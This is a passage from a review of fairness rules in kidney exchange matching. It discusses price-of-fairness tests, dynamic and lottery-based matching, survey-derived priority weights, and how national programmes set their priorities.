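McElfresh and Dickerson tested all three rules on 314 UNOS exchanges from 2010 to 2016. They gave every transplant equal weight, capped cycles at three pairs, and tried chain caps of 0, 3, 10 and 20. They also varied the probability of transplant success from 0.1 to 1, using the same value for every edge. For each combination, they recorded the highest price of fairness in any exchange and the smallest share of the achievable benefit that highly sensitized patients received in any exchange.

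The hybrid rule, with Δ set to 10% of the efficient matching's utility, guarantees a loss of no more than 20%, and it stayed within that limit. But when transplants were unlikely to succeed, it gave highly sensitized patients nothing in at least one exchange. The lexicographic rule with a floor of α = 0.1 always gave these patients more than a tenth of what they could have received, but its worst loss grew steadily as the probability of success fell.

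Losses grew because fair matchings often need longer cycles and chains to reach highly sensitized patients. Suppose the programme can carry out either a two-way swap between easy-to-match pairs or a three-way cycle that includes a highly sensitized patient. If every transplant succeeds, the cycle is better because it yields three transplants instead of two. If each succeeds with probability 0.3, the swap yields 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 expected transplants and the cycle yields 3 × 0.3³ = 0.081, so choosing the cycle reduces expected transplants by 55%.

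In the worst cases, a floor as low as α = 0.1 was enough to produce the largest loss when success probabilities were 0.8 or below. McElfresh and Dickerson explained that sparse exchanges have very few feasible matchings to choose from.

They reported the same result for the weighted rule with its smallest bonus. That bonus was 2, which triples the value of a transplant to a highly sensitized patient. One chart caption gives it as 0.1, but the procedure and the appendix give 2. A bonus of 0.1 cannot reduce efficiency by more than about 9%, so the test is not evidence against small bonuses.

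They also describe the lexicographic rule inconsistently. In both the preprint and the published version, the written procedure sets the floor as a share of what highly sensitized patients receive in the efficient matching, while the definition uses a share of the most they could receive. This is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, because the efficient matching would always meet the procedure's floor. The price of fairness would then always be zero, but the reported losses were far from zero.

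The test has two other limitations. The hybrid rule chose only among the matchings that the lexicographic rule had produced at α = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and a search of all matchings might have given different results. McElfresh and Dickerson also published worst cases and not averages, so a programme cannot tell how often either rule would perform poorly.

### What happens after the match run

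All of these tests evaluate each match run separately, but most unmatched patients stay in the pool, and their chances of a later match depend on who else has stayed or left.

In the earlier example, pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a three-way cycle, or pair 1 can swap with the pair of patient 4, who is highly sensitized. The swap produces one fewer transplant today. But pairs 2 and 3 are easy to match, and if both find partners at the next run, four patients will have received kidneys. The cycle would have matched only three, and patient 4 might have waited for years. If patients 2 and 3 instead become too ill for surgery in the meantime, the loss is permanent.

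A single-run study cannot distinguish between these outcomes, and its losses cannot be added up across runs. An average loss of 0.55 patients per run comes to about 40 over 73 runs, but the same person may miss out in several runs and be counted each time, or may receive a kidney a week later. Barkel and colleagues recommend simulating a programme over a period, usually several years.

In *FutureMatch*, Dickerson and Sandholm (2015) address this problem with a system that learns how to weight possible matches. Experts first choose a broad objective, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible. The system then uses records of all live-donor kidney transplants in the US since 1987 to estimate the quality of each possible match. Next, it estimates the "potential" of different kinds of pairs and donors, meaning how useful they are likely to be if they stay in the pool. A donor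 with type O blood, for example, may be worth saving for a patient who can take no other type. The system converts these estimates into weights, so an ordinary solver can take the future into account in each match run.

Dickerson and Sandholm tested the system on real exchange data, including with objectives that gave up some efficiency to enforce equity. Even with those objectives, it did better on efficiency than conventional matching, which optimises each run separately for efficiency alone. Planning ahead raised efficiency by more than enforcing equity lowered it. A programme that planned ahead without enforcing equity might be more efficient still, but the result suggests that a programme could introduce both together and be more efficient than before.

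Kahng (2016) pointed out in *Timing Objectives in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* that this approach can leave patients waiting because their donors may be more useful later, while their health declines and surgery becomes riskier. When Kahng added waiting time to the objective, the average wait generally fell in simulations with low death rates, with little effect on the medical objective. There was no clear trend at higher death rates.

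A Canadian study gives more direct support for planning ahead. Barkel and colleagues report that Carvalho and colleagues (2024) estimated potentials for 80 kinds of participant, using blood group and tissue compatibility. Their method improved the number of transplants, the average wait and their measure of fairness compared with matching one run at a time.

### Urgent patients or sensitized patients

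When a model accounts for deaths, critically ill patients also have a claim to priority, alongside highly sensitized patients. Gao (2019), in *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, compared a rule that matches as many highly sensitized patients as possible with one that matches as many critically ill patients as possible. The comparison is theoretical and uses a dense pool without chains, in which new pairs arrive at each step and unmatched patients may become critical or die. As in the 2014 proof, the losses come from O patients with AB donors, because each one who gets a kidney displaces another patient.

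Gao concluded that favouring urgent patients leads to fewer deaths than sensitization priority does, and put the difference at 9.18% of the deaths that sensitization priority causes by displacing patients. That figure appears to be a miscalculation. With n new pairs per step, Gao's formula and constants give a difference of 0.0105n deaths at step 10, as published. But Gao divided this by 0.1142n, while the formula and constants give 0.0164n deaths under sensitization priority. The corrected difference is about 64% of those deaths.

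Much of this gap comes from the sizes of the two groups. Gao assumed that 30% of arriving patients are highly sensitized and 14% are critical, so priority for critical patients displaces fewer people. If both groups made up 14% of arrivals, the same formula would give a difference of about 23%. The result also depends on assumed death rates of 35% per step for critical patients and 25% for everyone else, and Gao chose the 35% rate from limited evidence. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is too uncertain to guide policy.

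Gao proposed, but did not test, a compromise that matches critical patients with one another first, then any who remain with highly sensitized patients, then highly sensitized patients with one another, and finally everyone else. Splitting a sparse pool this way could rule out many exchanges, because a critical patient's only compatible donor may belong to an easy-to-match pair.

Chang and colleagues also simulated a pool over time, but they studied how to choose among matchings of the same maximum size. Many match runs have several, and the solver picks one arbitrarily. The researchers replaced that choice with a lottery that gives the best possible odds to the patients least likely to be matched. In single runs, the lottery gave a one-in-five chance to pairs that the solver otherwise almost never picked, without reducing the number of transplants. In the simulation over time, fairer selection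 could also shorten waits, and shuffling the pairs before each run worked about as well. The lottery does not account for sensitization, so it helps highly sensitized patients only to the extent that solvers tend to leave them out.

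## Who should get priority, and who decides

In 2014 Dickerson and colleagues left open whether programmes should give priority to highly sensitized patients, calling this "the most contentious issue regarding fairness in kidney exchange". Calculating the price of fairness cannot settle the question because, as they pointed out, the price can be calculated for any group of patients. The same formula would work for children, former donors or an arbitrarily chosen group. A low price therefore weakens one objection to giving a group priority, but it is not a reason to do so.

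### Asking the public

Dickerson later joined a project that looked to public opinion for reasons to give some patients priority over others. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues sought an alternative to weights chosen by committee. They had presented an earlier version in 2018.

The researchers first recruited 100 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read a short description of the kidney waiting list, then named four attributes that a national policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Behavioural health, such as diet and drug use, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. Whether the patient has dependents came next, with 18 in favour. Most participants did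 not find race acceptable to consider.

These counts show what came to mind, which may differ from what people would accept if asked. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers suspected that more people would have accepted criminal record as a factor if the survey had asked about it directly.

A second group of 289 participants chose which of two fictional patients should get a single kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol once a month or five times a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These traits combine into eight profiles, and every participant judged all 28 possible pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

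Neither survey tested priority for highly sensitized patients. The researchers discarded any attribute that UNOS already used, and UNOS gave points for sensitization. The eight profiles also left out how hard each patient was to match. The project therefore shows how public judgements could enter an algorithm, but not what the public thinks about the dispute that prompted the 2014 paper.

### From answers to weights

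To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which can also rate players from the results of their games. Each profile i has a score p_i, and

    chance that a participant chooses i over j = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The scores that best fit the answers became the weights, with the top profile set to 1.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often chosen | Weight |
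|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | None | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

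According to the model, about 81% of people (1 / 1.236) would choose the first patient over the second. Each of them may prefer the first patient only slightly, so this percentage doesn't show that a transplant for the first patient is worth four times as much.

The participants also never chose between different numbers of patients, such as two of one kind and three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it inappropriate to give up transplants based on these answers, and used the weights only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q, then chooses the matching with the highest total weight among those that include at least Q patients. Unlike the 2014 rules, this method can never reduce the number of transplants in a match run.

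A tie-break could favour highly sensitized patients in the same way. In about half of the 73 UNOS runs, strict priority caused no loss, so a tie-break on the same point totals would have served just as many of these patients. In the other runs, it would have favoured them only as far as it could without a loss. For example, it would never break up a three-way cycle to serve an O-AB patient, although highly sensitized O-AB patients account for the whole loss in the 2014 proof.

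### What the weights changed

Freedman and colleagues then simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the weights and 20 times without. Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs. The weights could have changed this share, because the choice of patients one day affects who is available the next.

Without the weights, patients of every profile had about a 62% chance of a match. With the weights, patients with the top profile were nearly twice as likely to get a match as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among under-demanded pairs, because a programme can match only some of them and the tie-break determines which. Other pairs usually found a match either way.

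The researchers next replaced the weights with a nearly flat set, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the profiles in the same order. The results hardly changed, which is a little surprising because the size of the weights can matter even in a tie. Suppose one matching includes a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, while another of the same size includes two patients with the second profile instead. The first matching scores higher under the survey weights, by 1.003 to 0.472, but the second scores higher under the flat weights, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases must have been rare or have made little difference, probably because most tied matchings differ by only one patient.

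It may therefore not be worth a programme's time to argue much over exact tie-breaking weights. The size of the bonus in the 2014 weighted rule is worth debating, because it determines how many transplants the programme will give up.

### When people disagree

A single set of weights does not capture disagreement among participants. Most preferred the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, but some did not, and the tie-break always follows the majority's preference. Rachel Freedman's follow-up without Dickerson, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), used the same survey answers to estimate how preferences vary across people. The method comes from economics, where researchers use it to describe how consumers' product preferences differ.

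Whenever a pair joins the simulated pool, the algorithm draws one set of preferences at random from this distribution and uses it to weight the possible transplants from that pair's donor. These preferences represent a view that someone in the surveyed population might hold, not the donor's own, so minority views sometimes decide a tie. As before, the algorithm considers only matchings with the most transplants.

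Freedman measured success by how each recipient's profile ranked, from 1 (best) to 8, in the preferences drawn for that transplant. Over 50 simulations, the median average rank was 3.24 with varied preferences, 3.66 with a single set of weights and 4.06 with no weights. All three versions matched about 62% of patients.

The improvement on that measure is real, but the measure favours the new method because only the version with varied preferences had access to the rankings used to score all three. The result shows that an algorithm can take varied opinions into account without reducing the number of transplants. The survey did not measure whether people would accept a system in which a patient's priority depends on somebody's moral views, drawn at random.

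### Equal chances for individuals

Another approach avoids ranking patients by using a lottery, rather than the solver's arbitrary choice, to pick among tied matchings. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a school that has three places and five applicants, two of them twins who will only come together. The school can fill its places with the three single applicants, or with the twins and any one of the others. Two leading commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, always returned the three single applicants, even when the researchers changed the order of the input. A lottery that picks that solution 40% of the time, and each of the other three 20% of the time, gives every applicant a 60% chance of a place.

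Farnadi and colleagues applied this reasoning to kidney exchange in 2021. According to Barkel and colleagues, Farnadi's team listed all the largest matchings so that the choice among them would no longer depend on the solver. The case for a lottery is that two patients with equal claims should have similar chances, and that nobody should miss out every time because of how the software works.

Demeulemeester and colleagues compared several lotteries on simulated pools of 10 to 70 pairs, without chains. One simple method goes through the patients in random order. At each patient, it keeps only the remaining optimal matchings that include them, unless none do. Among patients who are in some optimal matchings but not all, the worst-off patient in every pool had at least 40% of the best chance that any lottery could have given them. The method took about as long as finding a single matching. Simply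 shuffling the order in which patients enter the solver did much worse, giving the worst-off patient less than 5% of the best achievable chance in almost all pools of 70 pairs. Chang and colleagues had more success with shuffling, but they measured waiting times over many runs, and a patient with a tiny chance in one run may do better in the next, when the pool has changed.

A lottery among the largest matchings doesn't help a patient whom none of those matchings includes. Patient 4 in the first section's example is in this position, because the three-way cycle matches more patients than the swap that includes patient 4. Chang and colleagues analyse a graph of the same shape and show the effect of letting the lottery also pick the smaller matching.

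| Aim | How often the swap is chosen | Average transplants | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most transplants | Never | 3 | 0% |
| Highest product of all patients' chances | One time in three | 2.67 | 11% |
| Highest chance for the worst-off patient | One time in two | 2.5 | 17% |
| Strict priority for patient 4 (2014 rule) | Always | 2 | 33% |

A lottery can therefore give a hard-to-match patient some chance of being matched while losing fewer transplants on average than strict priority would. Chang and colleagues also prove that, if cycles may have up to three pairs, the programme can include any patient who belongs to some cycle while giving up at most three transplants. In the worst case, the patient's cycle needs two pairs that are already in separate three-way cycles, so including the patient replaces six transplants with three. Losing three transplants is a small loss in a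 large pool, but the average UNOS run in the 2014 data matched fewer than ten patients.

Lotteries and group priorities are compatible. Demeulemeester and colleagues assume that the programme has already written any group priorities into the problem, and they randomize only among the solutions that remain. A programme could first set a floor for highly sensitized patients, then draw lots among the matchings that meet it.

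### Equal chances across race and sex

Leaving race out of the weights, as the survey participants wanted, does not give racial groups equal chances. The frequency of blood types differs between racial groups. Sensitization can also differ between groups of patients. For instance, women are more likely than men to be highly sensitized because of pregnancy.

*Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* proposes that a programme respond by giving women and men at the same level of sensitization about the same chance of a match, which it can do by drawing lots among matchings. The paper explains that matching the same share of women as of men overall might backfire, because the programme would have to match more highly sensitized women, possibly at the expense of highly sensitized men who are just as hard to match.

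In theory, the price of fairness is typically below 1%. For a population that is 80% White and 20% African American, it falls to zero as the pool grows. For one that is 90% White and 10% Asian American, it is below 1% when average sensitization is very low and zero otherwise. These results rest on much the same assumptions as the 2014 proof, so they have the same weakness for small pools with many highly sensitized patients.

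In the simulations, the price of fairness depended heavily on how nearly equal the chances had to be. In pools of 80 white and 20 non-white patients, the stronger version of the rule reduced the total by about 6.3% and the weaker version by about 0.7%. But the weaker version gives only a loose guarantee to highly sensitized patients, who are the hardest to match. The permitted gap depends on the size of the groups, and each pool had only eight highly sensitized white patients and two non-white ones. For these patients, the weaker version allows a gap of 25 percentage points (0.5 / 2) and the stronger one a gap of about 6 points (0.5 / 8).

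The same simulations included the 2014 group rule, in its strict form and in a form that gives up no transplants. That rule helped highly sensitized patients, while the new one narrowed the gap in match rates between white and non-white patients at each level of sensitization. The comparison doesn't include how many transplants were lost under the 2014 rule, so we can't tell from it which rule loses fewer.

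The two rules also solve different problems. A programme that matched no highly sensitized patients of any race would satisfy the new rule at that level of sensitization, so anyone who thinks these patients deserve more transplants would still need something like the 2014 floor or bonus.

### What programmes do

Freedman and colleagues note that UNOS points depended on sensitization but also on which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had previously donated an organ. A 2015 proposal to revise the system covered CPRA and failed exchanges, in which a donor gives a kidney but the donor's own patient never receives one. Because the system adds all points into one total, enough points for one patient can outweigh a transplant for another.

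Many European programmes rank their objectives instead. Barkel and colleagues describe four steps in Spain's national programme:

1. Find the largest possible number of transplants.
2. Among those matchings, maximize the number of separate cycles and chains, which keeps them short.
3. Maximize the number of spare compatible links within them, which could provide a fallback if a transplant falls through.
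4. Maximize the total weight of the selected transplants.

Spain applies any priority weights last. Like the survey weights, they can break a tie but cannot reduce the number of transplants. They also have fewer ties to break, because the second and third steps have already removed some matchings. In the four-patient example, Spain's order of objectives would always select the three-way cycle, however many points patient 4 had.

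A kidney exchange can put other goals ahead of the number of transplants. In 2022, Glorie and colleagues studied what would happen if the Dutch national programme maximized quality-adjusted life-years, which combine how long patients live after a transplant with how well they live. Barkel and colleagues report that this would reduce the number of transplants by at most one a year and significantly increase the life-years gained. Such a rule takes into account that some transplants do more good than others. But it could also favour younger and healthier patients, as the survey participants did, and it does not specifically protect highly sensitized patients.

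Researchers have clearly built on the 2014 paper, and Barkel and colleagues trace later work from it, including the hybrid rule of McElfresh and Dickerson. There is much less evidence of adoption by programmes. In discussing fair access, Barkel and colleagues name no programme that uses either of the 2014 rules or the hybrid rule, but their survey is about mathematical methods and might not mention a change in one programme's policy. The UNOS bonus for highly sensitized patients came before the weighted rule, so in that case practice influenced the research.

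### Who should set the priorities

The 2014 paper left the choice of priorities to policymakers. In 2020, Dickerson and his co-authors on the survey project argued for involving representatives of patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, with access to expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. They did not recommend using their own weights in a real exchange, partly because people on Mechanical Turk may not represent the general population.

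They also thought AI researchers like themselves should be closely involved in setting the weights, because they can contribute technical insight and have a responsibility to understand the consequences. For example, the simulations showed that the survey answers would mainly affect under-demanded pairs, which few respondents could have guessed.

The researchers left the question of how to combine these groups to future work. They doubted that doctors should have the final say on everything, remarking that medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children.
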